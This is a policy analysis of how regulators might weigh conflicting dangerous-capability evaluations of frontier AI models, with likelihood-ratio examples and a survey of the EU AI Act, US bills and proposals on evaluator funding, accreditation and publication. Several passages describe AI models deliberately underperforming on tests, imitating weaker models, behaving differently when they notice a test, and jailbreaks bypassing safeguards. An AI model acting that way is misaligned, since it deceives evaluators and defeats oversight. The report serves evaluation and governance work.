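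Public institutes already have some practice at joint testing. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. For the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran the models and gave the other participants guides for grading the results. The participants mainly wanted to learn about methods, so they had little reason to defend a particular score. A regulator adopting this design should hide the AI judges' verdicts from the human graders, because the graders in this exercise could see those verdicts and may have been influenced by them.

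In a joint rerun, each evaluator should try the other's setup as well as its own. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends equal token budgets for comparing generations of models. To judge danger, though, the regulator should use the best result from either setup.

### Positive and negative findings

If a model has completed an attack under fair conditions and a second team has reproduced the result, the model is capable of that attack. Failed attempts elsewhere may show that it is unreliable, but not that it lacks the ability. A negative finding is evidence of safety only to the extent that the evaluator would have found the ability if the model had it.

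Token budgets strongly affect that chance. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours when the institute raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. No model it tested completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Even a score that has stopped rising may be too low. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit or a cap on turns can make scores level off.

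The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of such evidence. It is the probability of a finding if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is not. A ratio of 1 means the finding is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 is evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the ratio for a clean result as (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the test produces harmful behaviour from a dangerous model and an acceptable one, respectively.

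The table uses Kaur's illustrative rates and adds the effect on a regulator who began with a 20% suspicion that the model was dangerous.

| Test that found nothing | Likelihood ratio | Suspicion falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|
| Expert attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones | 0.11 | 3% |
| Expert attack that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of acceptable ones | 0.67 | 14% |
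| 520 prompts, where a dangerous model misbehaves once in 100 and an acceptable one once in 200 | 0.07 | 2% |
| 520 prompts, where a dangerous model misbehaves once in 1,000 and an acceptable one once in 2,000 | 0.77 | 16% |

Negative findings can be strong evidence, depending on how often the misbehaviour should appear. Kaur calculates that if it should appear once in 100 prompts, 520 prompts without a harmful answer are stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. For rare behaviour, the same result is almost worthless. Kaur also warns against inflating the number of trials. If an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, those attempts count as one trial.

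A negative finding based only on behavioural tests, however thorough, depends on the assumption that the model did not deliberately underperform. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that such tests cannot detect a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Real models may imitate imperfectly, however, and the paper cites work in which adding random noise to a model's weights exposed deliberate underperformance. A regulator should ask for evidence from tests of this kind before treating a negative finding as close to proof.

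A working jailbreak shows that a model's safeguards can be bypassed, but it is weak evidence of how much harm could follow. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so its experts would probably find one whether or not the model was especially dangerous. Finding a jailbreak therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for severity, and should barely change the regulator's estimate of it. To judge severity, the regulator needs to know which difficult tasks the jailbroken model can do that freely available tools cannot. That measurement was missing in the dispute over Claude Fable 5.

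### A worked example

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is over a capability threshold for cyberattacks. A government evaluator and an evaluator hired by the developer each report "over" or "under". The rates below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for real evaluators.

| Evaluator | Reports "over" if the model is over | Reports "over" if it is not | Likelihood ratio of "over" | Likelihood ratio of "under" |
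|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | 50% | 5% | 0.5/0.05 = 10 | 0.5/0.95 = 0.526 |
| Government | 70% | 10% | 0.7/0.1 = 7 | 0.3/0.9 = 0.333 |

An evaluator commissioned by the developer is more reluctant than a government evaluator to report a dangerous capability. When it does report one, that finding is therefore stronger evidence than the same finding from the government, but its finding of no danger is weaker evidence.

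To combine the findings, the regulator converts the 20% chance into odds and multiplies them by both likelihood ratios. This assumes that the two evaluators' errors are unrelated. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the commissioned evaluator reports "under" and the government evaluator reports "over", the new odds are 0.25 × 0.526 × 7 = 0.921. The regulator converts these back into a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.921/1.921, or about 48%.

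Suppose political pressure raises the government's false alarm rate from 10% to 30%. The likelihood ratio for its "over" finding then falls from 7 to 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the probability falls to about 23.5%.

| Commissioned finding | Government finding | Odds | Probability that the model is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under | Over | 0.25 × 0.526 × 7 = 0.921 | 48% |
| Under | Over, with political pressure | 0.25 × 0.526 × 2.333 = 0.307 | 23.5% |
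| Over | Under | 0.25 × 10 × 0.333 = 0.833 | 45% |
| Over | Over | 0.25 × 10 × 7 = 17.5 | 95% |
| Under | Under | 0.25 × 0.526 × 0.333 = 0.044 | 4% |

The two ordinary conflicts are almost equal, at 48% and 45%, but a regulator who always sided with the government would reach opposite conclusions about them.

Such pressure would probably increase correct alarms too. If officials changed the same share of all "under" reports to "over", the government's rate of correct alarms would rise from 70% to about 77%, and the probability would be 25% instead of 23.5%. An "under" report that officials left unchanged would keep its full weight, because they would have changed such reports equally often for dangerous and safe models.

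### When to act

The regulator should act when the expected harm from doing nothing is greater than the expected harm from acting. If the probability of danger is *p* and a missed danger does *L* times as much harm as a false alarm, this is true when *p* × *L* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means *p* is above 1/(1 + *L*). If a missed danger does nine times as much harm, the threshold is 10%.

In all three conflicts in the example, the probability that the model is over the capability threshold is above 10%, so the regulator should act, even though the model is more likely to be under the threshold. If both evaluators report "under", the probability is 4% and the regulator should allow the release.

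How much worse it is to miss a danger than to act needlessly depends on the action. A two-week delay for one more test does far less harm than withdrawing a product that millions of people use. If missing a danger were only twice as harmful as acting needlessly, the regulator would need the probability of danger to be above 33% before acting. It would still act in both ordinary conflicts, but not in the one with political pressure.

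By the same rule, a clean report needs a likelihood ratio under 0.44 to bring a 20% suspicion below 10%. The government's "under" is enough on its own, lowering the probability to 8%, while the commissioned evaluator's lowers it only to 12%, because the government evaluator misses fewer dangerous models in this example. If the commissioned evaluator had more time and a higher detection rate, its "under" could be the stronger evidence.

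### When both evaluators use the same benchmark

If two evaluators use the same benchmark, a flaw in it can mislead both. Suppose that in the worked example their errors overlap as much as the error rates allow, so the government evaluator flags every model that the commissioned one flags. Two reports of "over" then raise the probability to 71% instead of 95%, because the government's flag adds no information to the commissioned one. Two reports of "under" lower it to 8% instead of 4%.

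*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If *n* equally precise estimates have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, two evaluators are worth 1.33 independent ones, ten are worth 1.82, and no number of evaluators would reach 2.

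Overlap matters less when the findings conflict. With the same extreme overlap, a government "over" and a commissioned "under" give a probability of 50%, close to the original 48%. A shared benchmark can help explain the conflict, because it rules out a difference in tasks as the cause. The regulator therefore needs results from the same test to resolve a disagreement, even though it needs different tests to confirm findings that agree.

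### Theories of interested evidence

Economists have studied how to learn from people who want a particular decision. Their results are useful to a regulator only where the assumptions behind them hold.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and can tell when he is withholding something. Suppose, similarly, that each AI developer has one test score, which it can publish or hide. A developer with the best possible score publishes it. The regulator then knows that any developer hiding its score has a lower one, so the developer with the next-best score publishes too, and so on down to the worst. If the regulator assumes the worst about anything missing, developers do best by disclosing everything.

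This works only if the regulator knows that a test took place. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains that full disclosure breaks down when the audience is unsure what the speaker knows. Suppose a developer secretly commissions five independent evaluations of a dangerous model, each with a 50% chance of reporting "under". The chance that at least one reports "under" is 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). If the developer publishes only one such report, its likelihood ratio is about 0.97 instead of 0.526, and the regulator's 20% suspicion should hardly change.

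Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only some of the facts, so the salesman can present the most favourable ones. A regulator with time to read only three of ten reports should therefore choose the three itself.

Opposed interests can also produce better evidence. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares one investigator who looks for evidence on both sides with two advocates who each look for evidence on one. If the investigator finds strong evidence both for and against, the two cancel out and the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. An investigator whose reward depends on the decision therefore has little reason to keep looking. Each advocate is rewarded when the decision goes their way, so both have a reason to search.

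*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points out that Dewatripont and Tirole let the decision-maker commit in advance to payments that depend on the outcome. Regulators do not pay UK AISI or METR this way, so disagreements between the two are not contests between advocates. A regulator could create a similar contest by paying one team a bonus for each danger it demonstrated, while the developer's evaluator argued for safety. But the first team could prove its case by showing a working attack, whereas the developer's evaluator could offer mostly failed attempts, which are harder to verify.

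A biased source is also useful when its advice is surprising. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998), which builds on work by Randall Calvert, argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn leaders of harm in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. The commissioned evaluator's "over", with a likelihood ratio of 10, is an example. The argument applies only if the regulator knows which way the adviser leans, which is easier to tell with a developer than with a government.

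A regulator can score evaluators on past accuracy instead of guessing at their motives. Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives experts questions whose answers the organisers know but the experts do not, and experts who do well on these get more weight on the real questions. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that in 33 applications between 2006 and 2015, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 32 of 33 studies when tested on the same questions that had set the weights. The advantage shrank when they split the questions to test the weights on new ones.

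Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on the test questions will also do well on the question the regulator needs answered. With AI, the closest equivalent is to have evaluators test models whose abilities the organisers already know. An evaluator who did well on last year's models might still do badly on a new one that can detect that it is being tested.

Weak standards of evidence can also encourage more applications for bad products. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) explains that looser approval standards lead drug companies to sponsor trials of less promising drugs, and *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) adds that a good standard makes such trials unprofitable. That is hard to do in AI because tests cost little compared with the value of a release. If a test cost $350,000 and a release was worth $100 million, a developer could expect to profit from trying unless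 its chance of passing was below 0.35%. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the cost of evaluation will deter developers from submitting dangerous models.

### Three policies compared

A regulator could defer to the government, discount all commissioned work, or weigh each finding by its method. The next table compares different policies for 1,000 models, using the rates from the worked example, so 200 of the models are over the threshold. Each missed danger adds nine penalty points and each needless restriction adds one.

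| Policy | Dangerous models missed | Safe models restricted | Total cost | Total cost with political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the government evaluator | 60 | 80 | 620 | 780 |
| Follow the commissioned evaluator | 100 | 40 | 940 | 940 |
| Weigh both findings | 30 | 116 | 386 | 538 |
| Restrict every model | 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

Deferring to the government is simple, and in this example it is better than relying on the commissioned evaluator. But it ignores every danger that only the commissioned evaluator found. If there is political pressure, deferring is barely better than restricting every model.

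Discounting all commissioned work has a similar flaw. Ignoring it completely amounts to deferring to the government. If the regulator only cuts the likelihood ratio of a commissioned "over" from 10 to 3, the probability in that conflict falls from 45% to 20%, and a regulator that blocks releases above 33% would wrongly allow this one. Theory supports discounting a commissioned evaluator's reassurances, especially if the developer could have hidden other reports, but not discounting its warnings.

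Weighing the findings by method leads to the smallest losses here because it uses both sources. With these numbers, it means acting whenever either evaluator reports danger, but that is not a good general rule. If ten independent evaluators each wrongly flagged 5% of safe models, about 40% of safe models would be flagged at least once.

The advantage also depends on whether the regulator can judge methods. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader choosing between an adviser who shares the leader's aims and one who is better informed but more biased. It finds that the leader may sometimes do better without the loyal adviser, because the better-informed one then stays truthful. A regulator who can read transcripts depends less on evaluators' truthfulness, while one who cannot may have to favour the government's finding by default.

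### Nobody knows the error rates

These percentages are all guesses, but a regulator who simply trusts the government is also guessing that the government's errors are rarer or less harmful. Writing the guess down lets others challenge it and lets the regulator check whether a different guess would change the decision.

Suppose the regulator is unsure about both its initial suspicion and political pressure. The table gives the probability of danger when the government reports "over" and the commissioned evaluator reports "under".

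| Initial suspicion | Without political pressure | With political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 29% | 12% |
| 5% | 16% | 6% |

With a 10% threshold for action, five of the six combinations lead to the same decision. The regulator needs to investigate the pressure only if its initial suspicion was low.

Evaluators can also measure some of their error rates. Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability. If a test detected it in nine of ten reference models, the test's detection rate would be between 55% and 99.7%, with 95% confidence. That range is wide, but it would at least rule out the possibility that the test misses most dangerous models. The false alarm rate is harder to measure, because doing so requires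 models that everyone agrees are safe. The real detection rate could also be lower than the measured one if a model behaves differently when it notices a test.

A more serious danger is that officials will choose the percentages to justify a decision they have already made. To prevent this, the regulator should record its initial suspicion, the error rates and the cost ratio before it sees the findings, and explain any later change.

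If plausible figures still fall on both sides of the threshold, the regulator should look for better evidence before making a decision that is hard to reverse. In the 5% row, a short delay while a team outside the government repeats the test could help show whether the probability is closer to 16% or 6%.

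## What do laws and proposals say about who tests, who pays and who decides?

None of the main laws and bills on advanced AI specifies how a regulator should weigh a government evaluation against one commissioned by the developer. They mostly settle who may test and who decides, and many let developers choose and pay their own evaluators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, comes closest to a rule for conflicting findings because it would let the Commerce Department order a repeat assessment. Other proposals would change who assigns evaluators, how evaluators qualify and what they must publish. No prominent proposal appears to protect CAISI's staff from dismissal or gag orders.

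### Rules in force or enacted

| Rule | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who decides about release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the AI Office or its chosen experts if it has doubts | Each side pays for its own tests | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | The developer, unless the European Commission restricts or withdraws the model |
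| US executive order (June 2026) | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | Mainly the government | The agencies; the head of the NSA decides what to share | The developer on paper, but under government pressure |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Auditors that the companies hire | The companies | Not specified | Not specified |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Presumably the developer | The public sees the developer's safety reports | The developer |
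| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer | The public sees summaries; the state also gets confidential ones | The developer |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer | The developer | The public sees summaries; the state gets incident reports | The developer |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following a code of practice. The code normally requires independent outside evaluators for the developer's riskiest models, with exceptions if, for example, the developer has searched and found nobody qualified. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under Article 92, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including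 its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 92 lets the AI Office get its own evidence when the developer's documents are not enough. Before demanding access, the office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests, which is a good time to ask why two results differ. But the act has no formula for choosing between differing results. The Commission decides, and EU courts can review its decision.

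European and American officials may also disagree because their laws cover different dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills focus on mass casualties and very large economic losses, while the EU also covers harms such as large-scale manipulation. An evaluator applying European rules could find a serious risk that an American evaluator had no reason to test for.

The US executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that officials have created one anyway. Its best example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released only to a small group of partners on 26 June, two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI told the government who the partners were, and said it had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request.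 On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release.

The center, a left-leaning think tank, infers that OpenAI gave in because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, though OpenAI may also have agreed with officials about the risk or wanted to please a large customer. OpenAI mentioned no test result in its public explanation, as the center quotes it, so outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluation led to the limits or, if one did, whose it was.

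The administration finished its framework for these reviews in early August but declined to publish it. In a letter of 3 August, five Democratic senators asked what standards officials use, how they distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a capability that creates an unacceptable risk, whether outside experts can take part, and how a company can submit technical evidence or appeal (Office of Sen. Schiff (2026)). A company whose evaluator disagreed with the government would need all of these answers.

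State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose whether third parties took part in testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, but they don't have to invite any. A state official may therefore have no outside finding to compare with the developer's. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* says the outside audit is the main feature that sets the Illinois law apart. Auditors there must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but an auditor that relies on the developer's fees would be financially independent only in a narrow sense.

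California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, covers independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. The state can designate organizations that demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. Connecticut has a pilot programme for up to five such organizations. Kalkar and colleagues report that companies that pass an assessment there can get "evidentiary support" in civil cases. A favourable finding therefore has some legal weight in lawsuits, but not in decisions about release.

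### Federal proposals

| Proposal | Who tests | Who pays | Who sees the results | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | An organization that the Commerce Department licenses and the developer hires | The developer | Commerce and the developer together; the public gets a redacted copy | Suspend the model, with a hearing and court review afterwards |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | An organization that CAISI licenses and the developer hires | The developer | CAISI gets incident reports; the public gets the developer's safety reports | Fine developers $1 million per violation |
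| Anthropic's draft bill | An evaluator that registers with Commerce | The developer may pay | Commerce hears of an imminent risk within 72 hours | Ask a federal judge to suspend the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, before release, plus outside auditors | The government pays for CAISI and the developer for its auditor | The public, through the developer | Recommend changes, but not block release |

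The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. For them, an assessment would work like this:

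1. The developer hires a licensed verification organization and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems.
2. The organization reports at least every six months. It sends each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will fix any problems, and the organization has another seven to judge whether the fixes are adequate.
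4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.
5. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The bill would require smaller developers to have a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety rules, and would bar them from making the auditor's pay depend on the result. It has no such clause for the verification organizations that assess the largest developers, and leaves rules on those organizations' conflicts of interest to later regulations.

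Under the bill, protection is adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two evaluators could therefore agree on how well a model carries out cyberattacks but disagree on whether its protection is adequate, because one expects greater benefits from the model.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had already circulated a draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would license the verification organizations under that draft. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary appoints. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the June draft would also write CAISI into law, and some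 in the industry objected to its "aggressive auditing regime".

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI safety bill in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, evaluators' pay could not depend on their findings. The government could act only against an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that even then, neither the Commerce Department nor any other federal agency could stop a model on its own.

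An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill reflects the framework the company published in June. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes that framework as a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A rule that makes officials go to court first is much weaker, and Anthropic had a clear reason to want one after the government shut down its models in June.

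OpenAI's June blueprint would make CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that this would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest. She suggests giving CAISI a time-limited extension instead.

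Other proposals give the government a larger role. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Senate negotiators have discussed letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell's framework calls for testing by both the government and independent experts (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). Having two sets of testers would make conflicting findings more likely, but her published outline has no rule for resolving them.

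Several of these proposals would also override state laws. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the kind of laws the FRONTIER Act aims to displace. The bill sets no later date for overriding state laws, but it would give developers at least a year to publish safety frameworks. The largest developers would not need a verification organization until a year after the first one with spare capacity was licensed. Until then, there could be less outside testing than under state law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its effect on state laws made it harmful overall.

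### What happens when findings conflict?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". But the bill does not require a different organization to carry out the second assessment, so an evaluator could repeat its own mistake and appear to confirm the result. The bill also does not require the two sides to agree on a setup beforehand.

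If a government evaluator reported a grave danger and the developer's verification organization disagreed, the commerce secretary could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment, then for 90 days at a time with written findings. If Commerce had published test methods relevant to the danger, those findings would have to include an assessment that used them. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need that official's agreement, so a political appointee could overrule the department's own specialist.

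The developer could demand a hearing and see all the information behind the order, and the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported it. That is much more protection than Anthropic received in June. But the secretary could choose the hearing officer, and courts could hear only constitutional claims until the order became final. A judge could then overturn it only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion, so the government would usually win a close dispute between competent evaluators.

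The gap is larger in the reverse conflict, where the developer's own verification organization warns of an imminent catastrophe and government testers disagree. The secretary could then do nothing, even though the warning went against the interest of the company that paid for it. Congress could require the secretary to explain in writing why the government rejected the warning, much as European food regulators must explain their disagreements with other scientific bodies.

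The bill also sets no minimum for how likely a danger must be. It defines a catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material", and an imminent one as "present or impending". If a secretary thought there was a 48% chance that a model could carry out a devastating attack, the secretary might reasonably call that a material risk, and a developer might reasonably object that it was not imminent.

Anthropic's approach would let a judge, who employs neither evaluator, make the decision. The judge could make both sides show their evidence, but would have to learn the technical issues quickly while the model stayed available. Since only Commerce could bring the case, a warning that Commerce ignored would never reach the judge. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

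OpenAI's blueprint would let the public compare CAISI's finding with the developer's response, but the developer would decide whether to act on the finding. Bad publicity might be enough to make the developer act on a minor flaw, but it is a poor safeguard against a biological attack, because nobody can undo the harm after discovering that the developer was wrong.

### A fund that assigns and pays evaluators

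A central fund would stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. The Gujarat experiment, which assigned pollution auditors at random and paid them centrally, supports the idea.

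Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory fee, with a separate body to choose and pay the evaluators. They point to the credit rating agencies that banks paid to rate securities before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that did not get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The government had officially designated these agencies, but that did not protect investors from the effects of letting banks choose. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since it would license verification organizations but let developers choose which one to hire.

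The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto. If a company disputed a finding, a panel of evaluators who took no part in the first test would review it, and any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record. Kalkar and colleagues designed the panel for disputes between companies and evaluators, but a regulator could also use it when CAISI and a commissioned evaluator disagreed.

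The shortage of qualified teams would be a bigger obstacle to random assignment than cost. With the staffing and pay assumed earlier for METR's study of Anthropic, two such studies a year at each of six companies would cost about $4.4 million and take 660 weeks of expert work, or about 14 people working full time.

The more serious objection is that developers would still control the models. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing, data, funding or model access they needed were never more than partly independent. These projects differ from tests of unreleased American models, but a developer can weaken either by withdrawing access. A fund must therefore come with a legal right of access. Membership would also have to be compulsory, because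 the developers most worried about an honest audit would be the least likely to join.

Khan questions whether a new private industry is necessary. Governments usually license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five leading American developers. Government evaluators could also start sooner and would not depend on developers' fees. That is a good argument for giving CAISI more staff, but CAISI's reports stopped in 2026, which weakens the case for making it the only evaluator.

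### Accreditation

Accreditation is meant to keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too close to developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend several grades of certificate, with endorsements for particular specialities. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw certificates and would need government approval for its standards. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

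Kalkar and colleagues would also test evaluators with trial cases disguised as ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would show how evaluators perform when they don't know they are being checked, and could give regulators some of the error rates they now have to guess. An organization would be approved only for fields it had shown it understood, and could not sell advice to the companies it evaluated.

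The FRONTIER Act would penalize evaluators for missing a danger. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked. This would give evaluators a reason to resist pressure from developers, but also a reason to raise too many alarms, because the bill has no matching penalty for false alarms.

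The main objection is that an evaluator can correctly apply a bad method and get a misleading answer. Nobody has reliable measures for some of the most serious risks, such as loss of control. Certifying evaluators early might therefore reward familiarity with the tests developers already use. Officials could also withdraw licences from evaluators whose findings they disliked, so a body independent of both industry and ministers should make those decisions.

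### Grades of assurance

A two-day review from public documents and a three-month investigation inside a company can both be called an audit. Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, and his co-authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly judge a particular system. The authors recommend it as a minimum for advanced AI.
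- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information and covers risks across the company. The authors want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- **AAL-3** would require auditors to take even less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and decisions. It is not yet feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This is not yet feasible either.

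Grades would help a regulator interpret a reassuring report. The developer may still have withheld something important if a clean report is graded AAL-1, but this is less likely at AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to come with its assumptions and to expire when they stop being true, for example after the developer changes the model.

Officials may mistake an audit's level for a measure of the model's safety. The levels rank the audit's access and thoroughness, so a well-run AAL-2 audit may find serious problems, and a model with an AAL-1 audit may be harmless. Nobody has yet measured how many more dangers an AAL-2 audit would catch than an AAL-1 audit.

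### Guaranteed publication

A publication rule can stop developers from hiding bad results. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to report the results of every catastrophic risk assessment it had done under its safety framework before releasing a new model. Developers would then find it harder to commission five evaluations and publish only the best one, though they might try to describe a test with bad results as research outside the framework.

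If state or federal law officers thought a developer had redacted too much from a verification report, they could ask the Under Secretary to read the original and decide within 30 days whether the redactions were justified. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and its overseers and publishing a standard statement for everyone else. Evaluators could also report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not get a clean result by withholding records.

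The main objection to publication is that it could expose attack methods or trade secrets, but that risk rarely justifies hiding a test's existence or overall conclusion. A larger problem is that the FRONTIER Act's publication duties apply to developers, so they would not make CAISI publish a test that officials wanted to suppress.

### Protecting CAISI by law

Congress could give CAISI a permanent legal mandate, let the president dismiss its director only for misconduct or neglect, and forbid officials to suppress its findings. These measures would address the two clearest political interventions of 2026, the removal of a director after four days and the reported halt to publication. The June draft and OpenAI's blueprint would both make CAISI permanent, but permanence alone would not stop the president from dismissing the director. OpenAI would have the director report to the commerce secretary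 or another senior cabinet official.

The Constitution may limit how independent Congress can make a regulator. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. They cite *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, and *Loper Bright*, which is less relevant because it concerns the interpretation of statutes. Even a body like the accounting oversight board might face this limit, because in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Court struck down the board members' double protection from removal.

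Protecting CAISI's reports would probably be easier than protecting its director. Congress could require CAISI to list every completed assessment, publish a summary within a fixed period and send the full version to congressional committees. Officials who withheld anything would have to give Congress the reason in writing. Under a similar rule in the FRONTIER Act, Congress would receive emergency orders and any technical assessment within three days. A president could still replace CAISI's director with someone who avoided awkward tests, but hiding the results of completed tests would be much harder.
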